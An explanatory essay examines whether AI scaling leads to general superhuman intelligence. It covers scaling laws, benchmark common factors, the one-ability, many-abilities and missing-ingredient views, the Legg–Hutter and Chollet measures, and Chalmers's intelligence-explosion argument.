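# Does current AI progress lead to general superhuman intelligence? One trend or several distinct abilities

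## The question, the argument and the positions

When developers train an AI model with more computation and more data, it tends to get better at many things, such as programming, translation, chemistry questions and proofs. Most people who follow the field closely accept that this improvement is fast, but they disagree about where it leads. Some think the models are advancing along a single scale that leads to general superhuman intelligence, meaning ability above that of the best humans, or of large organisations of humans, across nearly all cognitive tasks. Others expect enormous gains in a few abilities and much smaller gains elsewhere, as Nathan Lambert does in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026).

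Two people can predict next year's test scores about equally well and still disagree by decades about when human-level machine intelligence will arrive. The research group Epoch AI compared forecasts for 2025 with what happened, and found that respondents who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 had done about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

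### How developers build and test the models

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, networks of billions of adjustable numbers that take in a text and produce a continuation. Training starts with text prediction. The developer gives the network a passage, the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word more probable. By repeating this over a large part of the public web, the network gains some knowledge of many subjects, because predicting the next word of a legal brief takes different knowledge from predicting the next word of a recipe.

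The next stage of training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good score. This works most easily where a program can do the scoring, for example by checking whether code passes its tests or whether a proof is valid.

"Scaling" means improving models by adding more of some input, and developers now scale three inputs. They make the text-prediction training run bigger, do more reinforcement learning, and let the finished model use more computation on each question, for instance by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, adds a fourth source of progress called "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets it act as an agent by using tools and working through many steps. He argued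 in March 2025 that all four would keep improving AI through 2028, and reports that so far they have.

For text prediction the payoff follows a fairly simple formula. Write C for the compute (the amount of calculation) that goes into training and L for the model's average prediction error, which researchers call the loss. Then, roughly,

L(C) = L₀ + k · C^(−α)

where L₀ is the error that remains because text is never fully predictable, and k and α are positive constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Each doubling of compute multiplies the avoidable part of the error by the same factor, 2^(−α). With α at 0.05, for example, a doubling trims it by about 3.4% and a tenfold increase by about 11%. Relationships of this type have held over several orders of magnitude, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*,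 a report from the policy research organisation RAND. They put the growth in training compute for leading models at four- to sixfold per year since 2010.

Users care about what a model can do rather than its prediction error, and researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of the best known is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 44% of it right in 2020, and by 2024 several models scored above 86%, while human experts score around 90%. Benchmarks quickly become less useful. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on the leading ones often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and that test questions often turn up in the training data.

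As of December 2026, the best models complete long computer tasks with little supervision. A common measure of their ability is the length of the software tasks they complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled human would need. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites measurements in which this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. This year AI systems have also found thousands of previously unknown security holes in widely used software, and a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

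### The argument in six premises

It's tempting to look at all this and extend the line upwards. But the step from "scores are rising" to "general superhuman intelligence is coming" needs quite a few assumptions, and people who reject the conclusion reject different ones. Spelled out, they are:

1. General superhuman intelligence and today's models lie on a common scale, so that it makes sense to ask how far apart they are.
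2. Scores on different benchmarks share a common factor: a single number per model accounts for much of the variation in its scores.
3. That factor is an ability, and it carries over to tasks nobody has tested.
4. The ability rises predictably with compute and data.
5. The rise continues past human level in every ability that matters.
6. Where abilities prove to be separate after all, automated AI research will supply the rest.

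Anyone with enough benchmark scores can check Premise 2, which is a claim about the scores themselves. Premise 3 is much harder to establish because it is a claim about what produces them. Rich countries tend to have both better roads and higher literacy than poor ones, so a single "development" score would predict both quite well, even though building roads does not teach people to read. Benchmark scores could similarly move together because the companies that spend more on improving their models at programming also spend more on mathematics and medicine.

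One of premises 4 and 5 could also be true and the other false. The formula above describes how well a model predicts text that people wrote, and a perfect predictor of human writing would not obviously be better than humans at anything except prediction. To exceed human level, a model needs some other source of improvement. Reinforcement learning provides one where a program can check the answers. It's less clear what provides one in areas where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

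The argument from rising scores to the conclusion needs all of the first five premises. Premise 6, the last, is a fallback in case one of them fails. If models turn out to have a bundle of separate abilities, some superhuman and some poor, but AI research is among the superhuman ones, then the models can work on their own deficiencies. Williams describes the outlook common among people who expect superintelligence soon as three claims: AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. This view rests mostly on the automation of research, and extrapolated benchmark scores mainly serve to show that the automation is close.

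### Three positions

On the one-ability view, benchmark gains mostly reflect a single underlying ability that also governs tasks outside the benchmarks. People who hold this view accept the first five premises. They can accept or reject premise 6, since automated research would only speed up progress that is already under way. People at AI companies express the view most plainly. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,386 AI company employees asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, one signatory writes of having found a way to turn "energy into compute, and compute into intelligence". Another thinks the leading companies are very close to AI that can exceed the best people "on almost every metric of intelligence". By Sarma and colleagues' classification, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also holds this view. At Davos in January 2026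 he predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across multiple fields within one to two years. None of these people mentions a common factor, but they talk about intelligence as one thing that more compute can increase, which is what the premises require.

People who hold the many-abilities view think the gains reflect separate abilities, and that developers improve each one with its own data and effort. Andrew Ng's letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* states this view well. Ng, a longtime machine-learning researcher and teacher, grants that training on the web made language models far more general than older systems that could only price houses or play chess. But he says that developers have more or less used up the web, and that progress since then has been laborious. If a company wants its model to be good at a particular programming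 language, or a niche in healthcare or finance, its researchers find or generate data for that niche, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. If they want the model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments for practising a narrow set of tasks. Ng calls the process piecemeal, and notes that a typical person generalises to far more tasks after seeing far less text.

Someone who holds this view can accept premise 2, and even premise 4 if it covers only the tasks that developers train for, but rejects premise 3. If each skill needs its own data, a high average is weak evidence about a skill that nobody has worked on, and premise 5 then holds only for the abilities that someone has found a way to train. Lambert's view is close to this. He expects superhuman engineering of AI infrastructure within a few years, but doubts that economically valuable superhuman abilities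 will follow outside mathematics and coding.

The missing-ingredient view is the stronger claim that general superhuman intelligence needs some capacity that present methods don't improve at all, however much data they are given. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI (reported in Fortune, 2025). He thinks language models lack an internal model of the world, grounding in the senses and the capacity to plan. He has proposed a different architecture that learns abstract representations by observing the world rather than by predicting words.

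Others think the missing capacity is fast learning. Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, rather than a large stock of skills acquired slowly, and puts the chance of human-level general AI before the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) similarly argues that people form compact abstractions from a few examples, while language models mainly store a vast collection of special cases tied to their contexts. If this view is right, premise 1 is wrong, because benchmarks measure the stock of skills, and adding to that stock doesn't amount to the ability to learn new skills quickly.

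LeCun's version is hard to test because it depends so heavily on the word "just". The models of 2026 combine text prediction with a great deal of reinforcement learning and long reasoning at the time of use. Critics can cite what these models do as evidence that he was wrong, while defenders can reply that it took more than bigger language models to build them. Bouchard's version is easier to test because it gives a number and a date.

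### Separate abilities, early superintelligence

Even if models have only a bundle of separately trained skills, as the many-abilities view holds, superintelligence may not be far off. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) concedes that progress in mathematics has favoured the parts where answers are easy to verify, such as finding counterexamples, over the invention of new theories. He still expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as next year. Earlier in 2026 he would have said it would take the better part of a decade.

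His argument rests entirely on premise 6. He argues that solving well-defined problems is the lesser part of mathematics, because the aim is to extend human understanding, whereas in AI research solving such problems matters more than understanding. A company wants to know whether a new training recipe gives a better model for the same money, and it can find out by trying the recipe. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields are very useful in this work, and current models already have both. So a system with uneven abilities could automate AI research, and the automated researchers could then develop the abilities it lacks.

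Superintelligence can therefore arrive soon even if premise 3 is false. Patel's argument instead requires that AI research is an ability within reach and that more research will produce the remaining abilities. Plenty of people doubt this. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical about self-improving AI. Lambert accepts a massive acceleration in engineering but denies that it will make models "dramatically different in nature". Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of the missing-ingredient view, on which current systems can neither reach general intelligence nor invent the architectures that could reach it.

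Even if there is a single scale, superintelligence could be a very long way up it, and each further step could cost ten times as much as the last. Whether there is one ability or many is a separate question from how soon superintelligence might arrive, but people in public debate often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other. Ng expects rapid progress from piecemeal improvement, along with many more years of hard work.

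### What researchers say when asked

Sarma and colleagues describe the question of whether scaling is enough as "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which is a lower bar than general superhuman intelligence. The disagreement, which they call the "capability crux", covers both whether the gains from scaling will continue and whether they lead toward general intelligence. Those who answer yes to both argue that scaling laws have held so far, that there's no principled reason for them to fail at any particular size, and that models have become competent across a wide range of fields. The other camp, in this account, ranges from people who want better architectures to people who doubt that fluent language involves any understanding.

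The many-abilities view doesn't fit neatly into this division, since Ng and Lambert expect no plateau. But the RAND researchers propose a test that suits it well. They note that both sides predict benchmark scores will keep rising, so the informative evidence is whether models trained in runs costing $10 billion or more also improve on new kinds of tasks, which is the question at issue in premise 3.

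The survey result that sceptics cite most often comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. It asked researchers how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The society's own report, AAAI (2025), lists 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, 67% had their main affiliation in academia and 19% in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of only those who were interested enough in AGI to answer.

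The wording of the question matters more than the sample. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, and it leaves open whether the reinforcement learning and agents of 2026 count as scaling up what existed in early 2025 or as something new. We also can't tell from the answer "unlikely" which premise a respondent rejects. LeCun and Ng could both give that answer, and so could Patel if he thought scaling would produce automated researchers who would then develop a different approach.

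Respondents' reasons are clearer from another question in the same survey, which asked what share of symbolic techniques (programs that manipulate explicit rules and logic) a system would need for human-level reasoning. At least half, said 61.8%. That looks like a missing-ingredient view. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 count against it, although the software that checks the proofs is itself symbolic.

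Sarma and colleagues report on a larger survey, of 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Its median estimate for a 50% chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken the year before. The median for the full automation of human labour was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap is the time it takes an economy to adopt a technology, but much of it seems to come from how the survey described the milestones, so either date is hard to rely on.

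Opinions also go out of date quickly. AI solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in September 2026. In a 2025 panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts had given an 81% chance of this happening by 2040, and another quarter had given only 30%.

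## What general superhuman intelligence is, and whether it is one quantity

Premise 1 is that today's models and general superhuman intelligence lie on a common scale. Such a scale would have to rank a chess program, a chatbot, a person and a machine nobody has built yet, and ideally it would also measure how far apart they are. Two researchers who later worked at Google DeepMind have defined such a scale.

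### A scale for every possible agent

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their mathematical version, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and after each action the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. Almost any game, test or job can be described this way. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

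An agent's universal intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where π is the agent and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of that environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

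The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, nearly everyone would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial that fits those four numbers continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

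Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, scores very low on this measure. If the shortest description of chess took 500 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^(−500) to the score. Deep Blue gains little anywhere else because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. A pocket calculator would fail for the same reason, since it is far better than any human at long division but useless in an environment that rewards anything else.

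The scale also has a maximum, which Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI reaches by construction. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer can run AIXI or calculate the score, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that describes something.

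Legg and Hutter's measure gives a common scale in principle, but nobody can say where human level falls on it. Legg and Hutter admit they don't know how well a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input, and they think people might not do especially well compared with some machine learning algorithms.

### DeepMind's continuum and its definition of superintelligence

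*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the measure to describe a continuum of machine intelligence. The continuum runs from present systems through human-level AI and superintelligence to an endpoint called Universal AI, which is AIXI. Real systems can only approximate this endpoint from below. Using a continuum allows the report to discuss the routes by which AI might move along it without first drawing exact boundaries.

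Their working definitions compare AI systems with people instead of using the formula. They define AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. To show how high this second bar is, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is limited to that of 2010 because otherwise the experts could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

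AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, aren't superintelligent by this definition because each is superhuman in only one domain. Chess engines and calculators don't qualify either. The report considers but rejects a stricter test, on which a system is superintelligent only if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference. It rejects this test partly because people might use AI to greatly increase their own abilities before any system passes it.

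Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the Legg–Hutter score literally. With ideal algorithms the score would rise smoothly with computing power, but the abilities of actual systems may be very uneven compared with humans'. They also acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one. The choice of programming language for measuring complexity could also matter in practice. Switching languages changes every description length by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of 100 bits can change a world's weight in the average by a factor of about 10³⁰.

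### Two models and one superintelligence

A smaller example shows how much of this machinery a definition of superintelligence needs. Suppose there are only two abilities, mathematics and project management. Model A scores 9 in mathematics and 3 in project management, while model B scores 5 and 6. To rank them with a single number we have to choose weights. If mathematics gets weight w and project management gets 1 − w, then

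A's total = 9w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 6w

B's total = 5w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − w

and A comes out ahead only if w is greater than 3/7. Nothing about the two models settles what w should be. A software company and a construction company could reasonably choose different values, and they'd disagree about which model is more intelligent. The Legg–Hutter measure makes the same kind of choice for infinitely many tasks.

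An agent that scores 20 on both abilities would have a total of 20 whatever the weights, while A never gets above 9 and B never gets above 6. People who disagree about whether A or B is more capable can still agree that this agent is more capable than either. Superintelligence can therefore have a clear definition even if there's no single scale for the systems below it.

The agreement also survives a change of units. If we double all the project-management scores, the threshold at which A overtakes B moves from 3/7 to 3/5, but the third agent still wins on both abilities. (Whether AI scores have meaningful units at all is a separate problem.)

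How far the models still have to go depends on the weights. A trails the superintelligent agent by 17 − 6w points, which can be anywhere from 11 to 17, and B trails it by 14 + w. Anyone who says a model is halfway to superintelligence has therefore chosen a set of weights, usually without saying so. Premise 1 depends on this distance as well as the order, because the argument from rising scores is about how quickly the gap is closing.

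DeepMind's phrase "virtually all" is slightly weaker than "all", so an agent that beats humans at 98 abilities out of 100 could still score below them overall under some weightings. But if its leads and deficits are all the same size, it scores lower only when the two exceptions carry more than half of the total weight. That weighting might make sense if those two abilities were bottlenecks for everything else, but otherwise it would be an odd way to measure intelligence.

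### Capability and generality as separate numbers

Some researchers would rather not combine a system's abilities into one number. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system by a profile of ten cognitive abilities. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, use two numbers, one for how much an agent can do and one for how evenly its success is spread over different tasks.

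They start by giving every task a difficulty h. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. Its capability is the area under this curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh. A perfectly general agent would solve everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, so its curve would be a single step. To measure how far a real curve departs from that shape, they calculate the spread,

S = √(2∫h·ψ(h)dh − Ψ²)

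and define generality as 1/S.

Suppose tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 100, and 1% of the tasks at every level are arithmetic. A calculator that solves all of the arithmetic tasks and nothing else has a capability of 1 and a spread of about 10, so its generality is about 0.1. An agent that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none above it also has a capability of 1, but its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. A strong specialist and a weak generalist can therefore have the same average score even though their generality differs. A chess engine is like the calculator, but it solves chess problems instead of arithmetic.

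Capability and generality are sometimes only weakly correlated in real data. Among 496 people who solved maze puzzles, the correlation between capability and a normalised version of generality was only 0.03. Among 48 people who completed letter series, it was 0.36. Two simple programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well on the same letter series but were less general than most of the humans, because they solved some hard series and failed easy ones that followed another pattern. In a test of object recognition, the correlation was 0.92, although Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the experiment's design may have caused this.

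One of their mathematical results bears directly on premise 1. If two agents are both perfectly general, the one with the higher capability can do everything the other can, so a single number is enough to rank them. The less general the agents are, the less we can infer from a single number about which tasks each can solve. How well one scale fits AI models therefore depends partly on the models themselves, and the fit could get better or worse as they develop.

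Whether one system is more capable than another depends on how we measure difficulty. People find it hard to multiply two ten-digit numbers and easy to recognise a friend's face, while for many machines the reverse has been true. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied two measures of difficulty to 419 programs for classifying flowers, a neural network ranked as the most capable on one measure and a much simpler linear method did on the other.

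Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping the word "intelligence" from the evaluation of language models and keeping only generality, which they define as expected performance over a range of tasks. They point out that we can want systems that do many things well without supposing that one hidden property makes them do so. This is the gap between premises 2 and 3. But calculating expected performance requires deciding how likely each task is, which is again the problem of choosing weights.

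### Intelligence as the speed of learning

A more radical alternative is to measure how efficiently a system gets good at tasks, rather than how good it is. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that a developer can buy skill at any known task with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. Intelligence, in his view, is what turns limited knowledge and experience into new skills. Schematically, each task contributes the average value of

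skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence. Skill is how well the system ends up performing. Generalisation difficulty is how much the behaviour needed in the final test differs from what the system's starting knowledge and training already supply. Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant new information that it received in training. The full formula also weights tasks by their value and averages over a chosen set of them.

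Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. If the first needed 0.3 units of experience and the second needed 0.7, their scores are 1 and 0.5. The first is twice as intelligent by this measure, although both perform the task equally well.

A calculator scores zero on Chollet's measure because its designers supplied the entire solution and left nothing to generalise. Chollet would call a finished chess engine a skill program, the product of an intelligent process, and would measure the algorithm or the people that produced it instead. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that AIXI should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method rather than the trained model. Benchmarks mostly test the trained model. More training data raises both the skill in the numerator of Chollet's fraction and the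 experience in the denominator, so a higher benchmark score could go with more intelligence, less, or the same amount. People who hold the missing-ingredient view can therefore accept every benchmark result and still deny that there has been much progress.

Chollet also rejects the idea of a single absolute scale, and compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so general fitness is a useful concept. But even a very fit person would die on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is specialised in the same way. People are good at finding short routes between points on a map, but bad at finding the longest route, and they can barely navigate in four dimensions. He therefore measures intelligence relative to a set of tasks, and proposes using the tasks that matter to humans. He doesn't conclude that superhuman intelligence is impossible. A machine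 could learn human tasks more efficiently than we do, or learn a wider range of tasks.

He presents this as a useful definition rather than the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. General superhuman intelligence is about what a system can do, so an inefficient learner with enough data could qualify. If a machine outperformed whole research fields at everything, it would matter little that it had needed a million times more reading than a person. Efficient learning matters most for tasks with little or no data, such as running an organisation that has never existed before.

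### An explosion without a scale of intelligence

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues for superintelligence without relying on a scale of intelligence. He begins with the traditional argument, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. A machine more intelligent than humans would be better than humans at designing machines, so it could design one more intelligent than itself, and so on. Chalmers notes that this assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare it between very different systems, then rebuilds the argument without that assumption.

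Chalmers's new version needs a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. Humans must be able to build a system with more G than they have, and any increase in a system's G must bring at least a proportionate increase in the G it can give its successor. If people can build a programmer 10% better than themselves, that programmer can build one at least 10% better again, and 49 such steps multiply the ability more than a hundredfold. If the gains instead shrink to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions lack adequate support.

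Runaway programming ability (G) would lead to general superhuman intelligence only if other capacities rose with it. Chalmers calls such a capacity H and requires only that it loosely track G, meaning that for any level of H, every system with enough G has at least that much H. This correlation needs to hold only for one type of system that the process could keep producing, not among humans or across all possible machines. The programmers themselves may even lag in H, provided that better programmers can build other systems that have more of it.

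These conditions are weak, but they still exclude some skills. If skill at negotiation rises by one point each time programming ability rises tenfold, it tracks programming loosely, though each point takes about 24 generations when programming ability improves by 10% per generation. A skill that levels off at some ceiling doesn't track programming even loosely, however good the programmers become. Chalmers suspects that enough capacities will follow to make an explosion interesting, but calls the amount of correlation a substantive open question. He expects science to be more likely to follow than happiness, and warns that abilities that go together in humans may not go together in machines.

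Dwarkesh Patel's case for early superintelligence has this form, with AI research as G, so it can do without premise 1.

### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

Kelly (2017) says in *The AI Cargo Cult* that the most common misconception about AI is that intelligence has a single dimension. He criticises a graph in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that ranks intelligence from small animals up to geniuses, as if it were loudness in decibels. On his website The Technium, he concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

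Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, makes a more careful version of the objection. Drawing on the psychologist Joel Michell, he says that the amounts of a true quantity must not only have an order but also be made up of smaller amounts, as a length of two metres is made up of two lengths of one metre. Nobody has shown this for intelligence. IQ scores rank people relative to one another, so someone with an IQ of 140 does not have twice as much intelligence as someone with 70. Brock compares this with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. One step up that scale can mean about twice the hardness, as from topaz to corundum, or about four times, as from corundum to diamond.

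Brock criticizes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared successive models to a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a smart high schooler, and extrapolated the trend. Brock also dislikes OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Economic value is a quantity, but it doesn't measure intelligence, since machine translation can drive down a translator's pay without making her less intelligent.

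The usual reply is that a rough ordering is enough. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* compares the objection to denying that machines could be larger than humans because "largeness" is ill-defined. A crane might be taller but lighter than a ship, and both are bigger than a person. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that intelligence is not one number but points out that humans still far outdo chimpanzees. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), argues that superintelligence could exist even if all five of his counter-claims about AI were true.

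This reply works against Kelly. An agent that beats humans on every dimension is smarter than humans in a sense anyone can understand, however many dimensions there are. To rule out such an agent, Kelly would need to show that no system can be excellent at everything at once, which is a claim about machines rather than about the meaning of a word.

Brock's objection is more serious because it applies to extrapolation. A rough ordering is enough to say that superintelligence is possible and to recognise it when it arrives, but not to predict when that will be. Suppose that the best humans score 10 on both abilities in the earlier example, and that model A, which starts at 9 in mathematics and 3 in project management, gains 2 points a year in the first and half a point a year in the second. Its average passes 10 after about three years, when it scores 15.4 in mathematics and 4.6 in project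 management, but it doesn't match the best humans at project management until year 14. Forecasts based on the average and on the slowest ability would give the same date only if the abilities rose together.

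## The common factor in benchmark scores

If a model's abilities rise together, its average score is a good guide to all of them. According to premise 2, benchmark scores largely rise together, and a single number per model, the common factor, accounts for much of their variation. Researchers have checked this on many tables of scores, and most have found one large factor. They disagree about how large it is, whether there are also smaller factors, and whether it has weakened since late 2024. That was when developers began releasing "reasoning models", which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

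### From a table of scores to a single number

The analysis starts from a table of models' scores on different benchmarks. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Every pair had at least five models in common, and the median correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. A model's rank on a mathematics test is therefore nearly as good a guide to its rank on a coding test as to its rank on another mathematics test.

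These figures depend heavily on which models are in the table. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks has scores going back to GPT-2 XL (2019), which almost any test would rank below Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Another covers only models released since December 2024, which may be close enough in ability for two tests to rank them differently.

Principal component analysis condenses the table. We first rescale every column so that its average is 0 and its variance (the average squared distance from the average) is 1. Then we give each of the K benchmarks a weight and calculate, for each model,

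w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K

where z₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first benchmark, w₁ is that benchmark's weight, and so on. The squared weights have to add up to 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum that varies most from model to model. The second is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and the rest follow in the same way. The variances of all the components add up to K, so if the first has variance λ₁, it accounts for a share λ₁/K of the total.

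Suppose every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r. The best weights are then equal, and the first component's share is

r + (1 − r)/K

If ten benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.73, a common factor explains about 76% of the variance. That figure mostly restates the average correlation, but the analysis can also show whether there is any systematic pattern in the remaining variance.

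Even random numbers produce a first component of some size, because a small table always contains a few accidental correlations and the method fits its weights to them. Researchers allow for this with parallel analysis. They shuffle each column separately to break any link between the benchmarks, recalculate the components, and repeat both steps thousands of times. They keep a component only if it is larger than 95% of its shuffled counterparts. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, did this for 22 models and four benchmarks, and only the first component passed. It had a variance of 3.73 out of a possible 4, against a threshold of 1.81. The second had 0.16, against a threshold of 1.30.

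Factor analysis, a closely related method, treats each score as the sum of contributions from a few hidden factors and a remainder specific to that benchmark, which includes measurement error. It tries to explain only what the benchmarks share. Researchers who find several factors usually "rotate" them, choosing new axes that fit the data equally well but are easier to name. Rotation can divide one general factor among several narrower ones that correlate with each other.

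### What g summarises in people

Psychologists developed these methods to study people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single variable, g, or general intelligence, to explain this. The average correlation between different mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and g typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores. g also predicts school and job performance. Psychologists still disagree about whether g corresponds to any one thing in the brain, and the same disagreement exists about AI models.

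g summarises the differences between people, so it has nothing to do with how able people are in general. If everyone improved by ten points on every test, all the correlations would stay the same. An ability that everyone has to exactly the same degree doesn't contribute to g at all, however important it is. A group of AI models could likewise have a very strong common factor while all of them were hopeless, or while all of them were superhuman.

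### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most models have no score on most benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but has only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A plain average would understate the ability of models tested only on hard benchmarks.

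They therefore estimate the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, an approach similar to item response theory in educational testing. Their equation is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%. The slope α determines how fast the score rises with capability, and depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A computer adjusts all C, D and α values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

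To get from a score s back to capability, we turn the equation around:

C − D = ln(s/(1 − s))/α

Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The first model's capability is ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and the second's is about one unit below it, since ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1. Their capabilities are therefore about three units apart. On a benchmark two units harder, with the same slope, they would score 50% and 5%. On one two units easier, they would score 98% and 73%. The gap between their scores shrinks from 61 percentage points to 45 or 25, but the gap in capability stays at about three units, so the method can compare models that have taken different tests.

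The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same amount to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so three units is nearly three times the distance between them. The published index rescales these scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

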